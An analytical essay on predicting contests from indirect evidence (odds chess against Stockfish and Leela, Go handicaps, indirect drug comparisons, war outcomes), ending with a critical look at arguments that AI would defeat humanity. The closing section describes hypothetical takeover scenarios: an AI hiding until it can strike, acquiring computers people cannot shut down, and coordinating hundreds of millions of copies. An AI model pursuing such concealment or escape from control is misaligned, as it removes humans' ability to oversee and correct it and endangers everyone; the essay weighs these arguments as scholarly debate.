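Nobody can use games between humans to measure how many rating points a knight is worth against grandmasters, because no human is strong enough to give a grandmaster a knight and break even. Suppose an engine starts without a knight and scores 50% against grandmasters rated 2600. Its rating would be 3200 if the knight is worth 600 points, or 3600 if it is worth 1,000. The 50% score is solid evidence about games with that handicap, but any estimate of the engine's rating in even games depends on an extrapolated value for the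 knight.

The rate also differs between games. In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so a missing piece matters less than it does in Western chess.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, whose online ratings convert to roughly 1100 on the international scale, wanted to know how much extra material he would need to beat Stockfish 14. He put its rating at 3549, which gave him about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the highest level on Lichess.

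| Stockfish started without | Games | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 9 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 |
| A rook | About 50 | 1 |
| A knight | A few | 0 |

He tried to avoid large blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, he started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

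By the same count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but an extra rook helped titotal far less. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so he was playing the opening with roughly equal forces and had usually lost most of his lead by the time the rook could join in. Resources that arrive late may be worth much less than their nominal value.

titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any advantage in intelligence, and he applied this to arguments about AI. His results do show that an extra queen was enough for an amateur to beat this engine. If we convert them to ratings, the queen was worth about 2,800 points to him.

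That figure looks suspicious next to another of Kaufman's estimates. In 2024 he judged that Carlsen, in a game with ten minutes each plus ten seconds a move, could give a 1400-rated player a queen and the first move and still have an even game. Stockfish would easily beat Carlsen in normal chess, but it lost nine games in ten to someone rated about 1100. titotal's rating is a rough conversion, and Kaufman's figure is a judgment, not a match result. Still, the gap is big enough to suggest that Stockfish was bad at this kind of game. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better with a rook missing, by setting traps that people find hard to see.

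### Engines trained to play a piece down

Leela Chess Zero, the engine that beat Andrew Tang in 2018, now has versions that specialize in odds chess. The earliest opened to the public in November 2023. It used an ordinary network with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the search assume a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives the assumed ratings as 3300 for the engine and 2800 for the human.

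Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they started from strong existing networks and trained each new one on 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games, a Leela network usually started a piece down against a network that imitates human play. The project also changed how the bots search in February 2025.

Engines' results against grandmasters with an extra knight improved quickly.

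| Date | Engine | Opponent | Time for the human | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 1 out of 6 |
| 2021–22 | Komodo Dragon | Three grandmasters | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 7 out of 21 |
| March 2024 | Leela with contempt | David Navara | 3 to 5 minutes, plus 1 to 3 seconds a move | 3 out of 10 |
| By November 2024 | Leela with a trained network | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
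| January 2025 | Leela with a trained network | Joel Benjamin | 1 hour, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| May 2025 | Leela with the new search | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 out of 16 |

The fairest comparison is between the three results at 15 minutes, where the engines' score rose from 17% to 33% to 83%. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) makes clear that the Lenderman match was unofficial.

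Nakamura won his first game, drew two and lost the other 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura then tried blitz with an extra rook and lost 9.5–4.5. With an extra queen and even less time, he drew the match.

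The best test at long time limits took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. Its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one computer.

| Games without a rook | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses | Opponents' average rating | Leela's performance |
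|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, slow games | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2166 | 2321 |
| Blitz against top-50 grandmasters | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2714 | 2909 |

The performance rating is the rating at which the expected score equals the actual score. The Jerusalem figure comes from 31 games, so its 95% margin of error is roughly 120 points either way. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

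In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won a game at below 97% accuracy, as measured by Lichess, and some players lost at above 90%. Leela typically wore the advantage down slowly until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games with a still larger advantage. Leela started without its queen, and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in about the first 300 games, after which the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The runner-up scored 25–32. A second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, opened in March.

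### Who chooses to play

Most of these games come from a website where people choose their handicap and time limit and decide when to stop. Nakamura planned three games with the extra knight but kept going because he wanted a second win. Others may stop after one win or not take the games seriously. The bots also change every few months, so a year's total combines results from several different agents.

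*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* shows how much the mix of players can affect estimates from handicap matches. One user had played more than a thousand games, enough to cause a spike in the results for a rating band. Few strong players took part at some handicaps, so the estimated break-even ratings there were extrapolations. The post's author won more often than the data predicted and guessed that the estimates overstated Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points.

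A prize for the first success biases the results in the other direction, because if enough strong players try, one may get a plus score by luck. Xiong's 59% in 34 games is compatible with a true score from about 42% to 75%, so it doesn't establish that he is the favourite at those odds. The Jerusalem event avoids most of these problems, so its 31 games are more useful than many thousands of casual ones.

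### Why ordinary engines play badly at odds

Stockfish's losses to titotal have two main explanations. The engine may evaluate positions with missing pieces badly because they hardly ever occur in normal chess. Or it may evaluate them well enough but choose moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly.

The best evidence that unfamiliar positions weaken an engine's play comes from Leela's ordinary networks. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that these networks played worse as more pieces were missing, and especially badly without bishops. They played as though the bishops were still there and neglected the squares that only a bishop could have defended. A wrong assumption about the opponent would not explain that mistake.

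Assuming a perfect opponent can also weaken an engine's play against a human in a handicap game. When the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so the assumption gives it little basis for choosing a move that would confuse the human. It may allow a trade of pieces that makes the human's task easy.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested this by changing only the search. Leela normally spends more of its effort on the opponent's best replies as it searches, so the imagined opponent avoids traps more reliably the deeper the search goes. Joshi's method stops updating the imagined opponent after a small number of visits to a position. It then picks that opponent's replies at random, in proportion to the search effort each had received by that point, while the engine's own moves still get the full search. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of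 a shallow search.

The table shows how often Leela won without its queen against one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions searched from 800 to 20,000 made the results worse. Searching more positions normally makes an engine stronger, so this is good evidence that the assumption about the opponent was hurting its play. The opponent in this test was not a person, but Joshi reports that the bots gained about 150 rating points against people online after adopting the method.

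We can't say how much each explanation contributes. The special networks learned from games in which both a piece was missing and the opponent made human mistakes, so their improvement could come from either. These tests also used Leela, so we can apply their results to Stockfish's losses only by analogy.

Good odds play involves more than fooling people. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, Kaufman argues that the side with the weaker army should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves, and that the engine must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances.

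### What a failed handicap shows

titotal's wins with an extra queen were real, but they were a fact about Stockfish 14. By early 2024, Leela was performing at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. After training for odds play, the bot performed at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal's rapid rating on Lichess was 1600. If all these figures are on the same scale, his expected score with an extra queen falls from the 90% he achieved against Stockfish to about 24% against the early bot, and to 9% or less against the trained one.

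Later reviewers of the essay made the same objection, and one wrote that the new bot had severely undermined its main result. When the essay came out, some readers had already argued that an engine built for odds games would do much better.

If an engine wins without a rook, at least one system can overcome that disadvantage against those opponents, and a better one presumably could too, whereas a loss shows only the limits of that particular engine.

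The current results aren't an upper limit. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that a new network for several of the larger handicaps added about 100 points, and in December 2025 the project expected its odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines do in standard chess.

### What material and time still buy

titotal's basic point survives, because some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome. Under the rules of chess, a side with only a king can never give checkmate, so a perfect player would still score at most a draw. Less extreme handicaps can also be enough. One reader of the LeelaPieceOdds post, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela still had its queen and both rooks. The reader explained that a clever search is less useful when there are few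 moves to search through.

The exchange rate varies widely between these cases and even games. After Jerusalem, the project estimated what rating a human would need to score evenly in slow games.

| Leela starts without | Even score against a player rated |
|---|---|
| A knight | About 2600 |
| A rook | About 2400 |
| Two knights | About 2000 |

The estimate for two knights is the weakest. Leela's performance rating in the five games played was only 1743, and the estimate allows for underrated children among its opponents.

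Suppose Leela is rated between 3430 and 3700 against people in even games, the range that different conversions gave for a top engine. Playing without a knight then lowers its rating by about 830 to 1,100 points, and playing without a rook instead lowers it by only another 200. Someone who had measured only the difference between a knight and a rook, and assumed 200 points for every pawn's worth of material, would have expected a knight to be worth about 600. That estimate is too low partly because a piece is worth fewer rating points against weaker players, a pattern Kaufman noticed among his students.

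Thinking time changes the rate as well. With a rook missing, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games, almost 600 points lower. The usual estimate of how much people improve between those time limits is about 500 points. Extra time helps the side with more material because that side mostly needs to avoid mistakes. Kaufman thinks Nakamura, given an extra knight, would be about level with Leela at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, won his match with an hour for each game. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* lists two wins for him, one for Leela and five draws.

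People can also prepare. In *at classical time control(assume for the discussion 90+30)*, Blass predicts that top players who scored 50% at some handicap would learn from the match and win a rematch. Xiong's experience fits that prediction. He had a losing record on his first day and said that many earlier fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, another player describes beating the knight-odds bot with an opening line about 250 years old.

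### Handicaps in Go

Go's ranking system has handicaps built in. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, traditionally one for each rank of difference between amateurs.

For years, Go programs needed handicap stones to beat professionals. In 2008 MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with nine extra stones, and in 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with four. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won. These were single games against different people, but a change from receiving nine stones to giving two is too large to be luck.

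Games without a handicap had already become uninformative by then. Master, a version of AlphaGo, won 60 straight online games against professionals around the start of 2017, which puts it at least 480 Elo points ahead of them.

DeepMind also estimated that Master was three stones stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its researchers warned that this estimate, which came from games between the two programs, might not apply to games against people.

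Handicap stones measure the gap in skill between two players only while both play in their usual way. Kellin Pelrine used the ring attack to beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, a result that, taken at face value, would put him far above every professional.

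## How indirect predictions have fared

Sometimes two agents or treatments that had been compared only indirectly are later tested against each other, and the estimate can be checked against the result. Medicine has the largest record of such checks. Regulators often approve a new drug after trials against a placebo, so its maker has little reason to pay for a trial against a rival drug. Doctors still have to choose between the two drugs, so statisticians use each drug's placebo trials to estimate the difference between them.

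### Two drugs and a placebo

Bucher and colleagues published the standard method for indirect comparisons in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). It compares two drugs that were each tested against a placebo, treating the placebo as the common opponent.

| Trial | Recovered on the drug | Recovered on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60 | 40 | 2.25 |
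| Drug C | 50 | 40 | 1.50 |

The odds of recovery are 60 to 40 with drug A and 40 to 60 with its placebo. Dividing the first by the second gives A's odds ratio, 2.25. Dividing that by drug C's odds ratio gives 1.5 for A against C, which is equivalent to subtracting C's log odds ratio from A's.

The indirect comparison of A with C combines the errors in both odds ratios. The standard error of A's log odds ratio is √(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/40 + 1/60), or 0.29, and C's is about the same. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.41, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio of A against C runs from 0.68 to 3.3. A direct trial with the same 400 patients and the same recovery rates would have given 1.01 to 2.2.

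Bucher and colleagues warn against comparing the 60% on drug A directly with the 50% on drug C, because the second trial might have recruited sicker patients. Sicker patients would do worse on the placebo too, so comparing each drug with the placebo group in its own trial removes much of the problem.

An indirect comparison of treatments to prevent a type of pneumonia in people with HIV favoured the same treatment as direct trials did, but suggested a larger benefit. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37, while the direct trials gave a risk ratio of 0.64. Odds ratios are usually further from 1 than risk ratios, so comparing the two numbers exaggerates the disagreement, which was not statistically significant.

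*Network meta-analysis* extends the method to many treatments by combining all the direct and indirect comparisons between them, much as a rating system estimates all its ratings from many results at once.

*Transitivity* has a separate meaning in medicine. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, define it as a requirement that the sets of trials be similar, on average, in everything that could change the relative effects. Their example compares dietary advice from doctors with advice from nurses, using dietitians as the common comparator. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other, the dietitian treatments would differ and the subtraction could mislead. The same problem would arise in chess if A had played B at one minute a game and B had played C at two hours.

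### The record in medicine

Three studies have counted how often the evidence disagrees by more than chance would easily explain.

| Study | What it checked | Significant disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Song, Altman and colleagues (2003), in *Validity of indirect comparison for estimating efficacy of competing interventions* | 44 comparisons | 3 (7%) |
| Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* | 112 loops of three treatments | 16 (14%) |
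| Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics* | 201 networks of four or more treatments | 28 (14%) |

Chance alone would produce about 5%. The 2011 study covered 1,552 trials with 478,775 patients and used separate trials for each direct comparison and its indirect counterpart. The 2021 study tested each network as a whole, so its 14% isn't quite the same measurement.

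The other 86% did not all agree. Most loops in the 2011 study contained few trials, so their margins of error were wide enough to hide large differences. Veroniki and colleagues estimate that 12% to 20% of networks are truly inconsistent, if their test detects between half and four fifths of them.

Indirect comparisons also miss many real differences. In the 2011 study, 39 direct comparisons showed a significant difference between two treatments. The indirect estimate was significant in the same direction in 13 of these cases, not significant in 25, and significant in the opposite direction in one.

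The errors didn't consistently favour one side. In 65 loops where one treatment was newer or more intensive, the indirect estimates were on average close to the direct ones. This is more reassuring for someone averaging over many comparisons than for someone relying on a single one.

Direct and indirect comparisons gave opposite answers about two treatments for rosacea, a skin condition. A direct trial found azelaic acid worked better than metronidazole, with an odds ratio of 0.55 for treatment failure. The indirect estimate from six placebo-controlled trials was 2.68, which favoured metronidazole. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) examined the case in detail in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate...*.

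Differences between the placebo groups explain much of the conflict. Treatment failed in 74% of placebo patients in the metronidazole trials but only 48% in the azelaic acid trials, so metronidazole had more room to improve on its placebo. Treatment still failed in about half of the patients on metronidazole, compared with about 30% of those on azelaic acid. The crude method that Bucher and colleagues warn against would therefore have favoured azelaic acid, as the direct trial did. But the direct trial may have been too favourable to azelaic acid, since it tested a new gel and the gel's manufacturer had funded the trial's authors.

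Direct evidence can be less reliable than indirect evidence. *Consistency between direct trial evidence and Bayesian Mixed Treatment Comparison* looked at pegfilgrastim, a drug that prevents a dangerous fever after chemotherapy. In a head-to-head trial against no treatment, the risk of this fever with the drug was 8% of the risk without it. An analysis that added indirect evidence raised the estimate to 27%. When researchers included later head-to-head trials, the direct estimate rose to 29%.

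The record of indirect predictions in medicine is mostly encouraging for modest claims, such as one drug being somewhat better than another. It offers little support for predicting odds of 100 to 1, because few drugs differ by nearly that much.

### AlphaGo before it met Lee Sedol

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a match in March against Lee Sedol, a far stronger player than Fan. For about six weeks before the match, people had to predict its outcome from five published games and a rating.

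One forecaster on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, calculated AlphaGo's chance against Lee from ratings. AlphaGo's estimated rating was 3140, Fan's was 2916 and Lee's was 3515. The 375-point gap between AlphaGo and Lee gave AlphaGo a 10% chance. The forecaster added five percentage points because the program would probably improve before March, then raised the forecast to 25% because the site's crowd forecast was 55%.

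The 10% was AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game, but the question was about a five-game match. A player with a 10% chance in each game wins at least three of the five less than 1% of the time, so the ratings made AlphaGo a much bigger underdog than the forecaster realised.

AlphaGo won 4–1. If its chance of winning each game had been 10%, it would have won at least four of the five games in only about one in 2,200 matches, so bad luck doesn't plausibly explain why the estimate was so far off.

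Most top professionals had also expected Lee to win. According to *Part 4* (2016), a blog post about the match, they had studied the Fan games and seen apparent mistakes by AlphaGo, as well as mistakes by Fan that Lee was very unlikely to make. But Hajin Lee, a professional and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

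The first of the evidence's two weaknesses was its link to human players. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* pointed out that DeepMind had anchored its rating scale to Fan. AlphaGo had beaten him five times in a row, which set no upper limit on its strength. That result was almost three times as likely for a player of Lee's strength as for one at AlphaGo's rating of 3140, who would lose at least one of five games to Fan about 70% of the time.

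The second was that the program would change between the October version, which the professionals judged, and the March version, which Lee would face. Before the match, SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* listed ways to improve it, such as training its position-evaluation network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. The forecaster's extra five percentage points amounted to about 75 rating points of improvement, but AlphaGo needed 375 to be level with Lee.

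Past experience with computer Go made such a jump hard to imagine. According to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, AI researchers had thought it would take about another ten years for a program to beat a professional. DeepMind's team had the best evidence, and team member Chris Maddison told Haikara that internal tests had given them confidence, but that nobody had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did after October.

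The public evidence doesn't show how much of the error came from underrating the October version and how much from underestimating how much it improved afterward. Maddison's account suggests that the improvement mattered a great deal. If so, the rating formula may have worked reasonably well for the October version, which never played Lee.

Crowd forecasters did better than the professionals. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows that its 571 forecasters made AlphaGo the favourite from 9 February, a month before the first game. Their final forecast of 98% is less impressive because they made it on 12 March, when the match was well under way.

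AlphaGo's results against other professionals predicted its May 2017 match well. Its opponent was Ke Jie, whom the University of Alberta described as the world's top-rated player. The Master version of AlphaGo had already won 60 straight online games against professionals, which implied at least a 94% chance of winning each game against similar opponents. That gives at least an 83% chance of winning all three games against Ke, and AlphaGo won all three.

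Ke had already lost to Master online, so this was their first official match but not strictly their first meeting. Three wins are also a weak test, since a player would win all three games against an equal opponent an eighth of the time. Still, the forecast had a much better basis than the one in 2016, because it used 60 games against many strong humans instead of five against one weaker human, and the program had less time to change before the match.

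### Predicting wars from resources

Wars have no rating list, so theorists often start from the resources on each side. A *contest success function* turns those resources into a probability of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known version in 1980 to study lobbying, and others have applied it to war:

P(A wins) = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the two sides' resources, and m measures how decisive resources are. When m is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with resources in place of strength. Jones's results for Hex programs fit that case, with computing power as the resource.

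| Advantage in resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 to 1 | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

Another version, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1989, makes the log-odds proportional to the difference in resources, rather than dependent on their ratio. A side with 2 divisions against 1 then has the same advantage as a side with 101 against 100, whereas under Tullock's formula the first side's advantage is much bigger.

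Either function could in principle predict the outcome of a war between states that have never fought and have no common opponent. But the prediction requires a value for m, and m has not been stable across past wars.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined asymmetric wars since 1800, which he defined as those in which the stronger side had at least five times as much power as the weaker. He measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two, because strong states have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars.

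A state with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would meet that threshold.

The weaker side has also won more often over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the figures by half-century. The last column shows the value of m that would produce each result if every war had been fought at exactly 5 to 1.

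| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 1.25 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 0.84 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 0.39 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | −0.03 |

Someone who fitted m to the wars of the early nineteenth century would have given the stronger side an 88% chance of winning in the late twentieth, when it won slightly less than half the time. Some of the wars were more lopsided than 5 to 1, and accounting for this would bring the positive values of m even closer to zero.

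Part of the explanation is that a weak side counts as winning if the strong side gives up. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a strong state often has less at stake and quits when the war becomes unpopular at home, as the United States did in Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft objects that this can't explain the trend, because the power ratios in his comparison stay the same. He thinks the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact, so a strong army loses when it chooses the wrong strategy for its opponent's. In rating terms, war would then have a large cyclic part, which no single measure of power can capture.

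He opens by making the same point with a boxing match. None of George Foreman's opponents had lasted more than three rounds before he fought Muhammad Ali in 1974, and few people expected Ali to win. Ali leaned on the ropes, let Foreman tire himself out punching, and knocked him down in the eighth round.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested a common measure of national power more directly in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. Each state has an index score based on its population, industry and military, and the *capability ratio* is one state's share of the two states' combined score. The ratio has the same form as Tullock's function with m equal to 1. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, it predicted the outcomes of international disputes no better than random guessing. Carroll and Kenkel then trained a machine-learning model on the same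 underlying data, and its scores predicted outcomes better. The data therefore contained useful information about who would win, much of which the ratio did not capture.

### The wars that did not happen

These records cover only the conflicts that took place, and states try to avoid wars they expect to lose. Suppose 100 weak states each face an enemy five times as powerful. Twenty have a hidden advantage, such as mountains or a determined population, which gives each of them a 50% chance of winning. The other 80 each have a 5% chance. If all of them fought, the weak states would win about 14 of the 100 wars.

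But suppose the 20 with a hidden advantage all fight, only 20 of the others do, and the remaining 60 give in to their enemy's demands. The weak states win 11 of the 40 wars, or 27.5%. Power predicts the results of these wars much less well than it would have if every state had fought.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Arreguín-Toft generally treats the strong side as the attacker, and if strong states attack only when they expect to win, power will look more decisive than it is. The list of wars alone doesn't show which effect is larger, so historical win rates are a poor guide to a war that neither side could avoid, though a better one to wars that both sides chose to fight.

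### Whether similarity makes the prediction better

Indirect predictions should do best when the new contest closely resembles the old ones. Medicine, Go and war loosely fit that pattern. Trials of the same drugs follow similar rules, and most indirect estimates in medicine don't detectably conflict with the direct ones. AlphaGo changed between its two matches, and the 2016 forecast failed. Wars differ in terrain, aims and strategy, and a simple ratio of power predicts their outcomes badly.

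Three fields are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in other ways. An army can change its behaviour in response to a rival, which a drug can't do. The medical figures are counts of significant disagreements across hundreds of comparisons, while the Go forecast concerned a single match.

Medicine allows a fairer test, because some sets of trials resemble each other more than others. A comparison of paracetamol plus codeine with paracetamol alone for pain after surgery, described in a 2003 study by Song and colleagues, supports the expectation. Direct trials found that adding codeine helped by 7.0 points on the pain measure, but the indirect estimate was −1.2. Many of the placebo trials had used about half the dose. When the analysis included only trials with matching doses, the indirect estimate rose to 5.7, close to the direct estimate of 7.3. However, its margin of error grew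 to 11 points either way, so the comparison could no longer detect a moderate disagreement.

Xiong and colleagues tested the idea on 94 systematic reviews. Two assessors scored how similar the trials in each review were, from 1 to 5, without seeing the indirect results. Significant disagreements were about as common in high-scoring reviews as in low-scoring ones. The rosacea trials, which had given opposite answers, scored about the same as trials with no significant disagreement.

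The assessors had only two or three days for each review and often disagreed about which differences mattered. An average score can also hide one crucial difference, although using each review's lowest score instead didn't help. A specialist in each disease might have done better.

More elaborate measurements have a similar problem. Spineli (2024), in *An empirical study on 209 networks of treatments*, calculated how much the trials in each network differed in their recorded characteristics. By the stricter of two thresholds, every network she analysed had differences large enough to threaten an indirect comparison. Yet Veroniki and colleagues found significant inconsistency in only one network in seven. The inconsistency tests may be missing many conflicts, or most of the recorded differences may have little effect on the results. The thresholds may also be too strict, since Spineli had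 to borrow them from a different statistic.

The medical evidence therefore doesn't show that indirect predictions are better when the trials look more alike. Some kinds of similarity probably do matter, as the codeine doses suggest, but people have been poor at recognising in advance which ones. Forecasters who call two contests "similar enough" should say which differences they checked and, where possible, how far off earlier predictions were when the same differences were present.

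## The argument that AI would defeat humanity

People who predict that AI would win a conflict with humanity argue mostly from chess, the history of technology and the number of AI systems that could run at once. None of the contests in the medical, Go or military records closely resembles such a conflict.

The best-known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes the same case and describes superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

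MIRI separates whether such an AI would be motivated to wipe out humanity from whether it could. The book covers the second question in a chapter called "We'd Lose", which has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*. A win probability assumes that the contest takes place, so it depends only on ability. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. That figure includes the chance that the AI would try, so they must think an AI that tried would be at least that likely to succeed.

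A side that expects to lose has less reason to fight, so whether a conflict starts depends partly on who is likely to win. But Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides would probably misjudge each other. A conflict could therefore start even if the AI had little chance of winning.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

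Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument from chess on the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* We can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would require playing at least as well as Stockfish, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. They think that as an AI gets smarter, its actions in the real world likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, makes a similar comparison in a passage that MIRI quotes, calling the world "a larger chess board".

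A weak chess player can predict that Stockfish will beat them without being able to explain how. This is a good answer to people who say that AI can't be dangerous unless someone can explain how it would win.

But the argument doesn't establish that an AI would be as good at defeating humanity as Stockfish is at chess. A passenger who doesn't know the route can still predict that a taxi will reach the airport, because taxis usually do. Confidence in Stockfish similarly comes from decades of engines playing chess. MIRI expects AI to outmatch people in real conflicts as soon as it can take part in them, which is the point critics dispute.

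Yudkowsky defends the idea of general superiority in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story about an amateur who won't admit that a visiting chess master is better. Another character explains why one rating can predict results even though players have different strengths. If we compared two players' likely moves in every position, one player's would be better in perhaps nine out of ten. She adds that many arguments against the possibility of superhuman intelligence would also prove that people can't be smarter than squirrels.

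The master in the story is more cautious about life outside chess. He says that one player can be "just better" than another because chess is a smaller universe than the Earth. In a conflict involving factories, laboratories and governments, one side might not have all the advantages.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated by parables and analogies, instead of evidence. MIRI itself lists relying too much on analogies as a common mistake people make about AI, and some of its case doesn't depend on chess.

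### Speed and numbers

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Every week, they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI expects them to defeat the rest of humanity because they would have better technology, just as a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation such a system would need:

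1. Training the system takes 10^30 calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second.
3. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. The same computation could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

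The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Cotra's central estimate is about ten times the figure Karnofsky uses, and substituting her estimate alone would cut the population to about 30 million. But he notes that using her central estimates throughout would make the population larger.

### The argument in five premises

We can rebuild both versions of the argument as one inference:

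1. AI systems exceed people at the relevant skills, or match them and greatly increase in number.
2. Those skills and numbers decide who wins.
3. The advantage outweighs the resources that people start with.
4. People don't coordinate or adapt well enough to offset the advantage.
5. The AI systems act as one side.

It follows that AI systems would almost certainly win if they tried to defeat humanity.

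| Premise | MIRI's support | Karnofsky's support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skills | Computers are faster than brains and easier to enlarge | Human-level skill is enough with hundreds of millions of copies |
| 2. What decides the contest | Faster thinkers develop better technology | A large, skilled population can build up wealth and weapons |
| 3. Resources | The AI hides until it can strike decisively | AI systems first acquire computers that people can't shut down |
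| 4. Human response | Competing developers carry on, and the economy comes to depend on AI | Warning signs may come too late |
| 5. One side | Mostly pictures a single system far ahead of everyone | Assumes that AI systems coordinate |

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 59%. For that chance to reach 99%, each premise would need a probability of about 99.8%. But AI might also win even if one of the premises were false, for example if a single system were so far ahead that it needed no allies. The product of the probabilities is therefore a minimum for AI's chance of winning, if the individual estimates are right.

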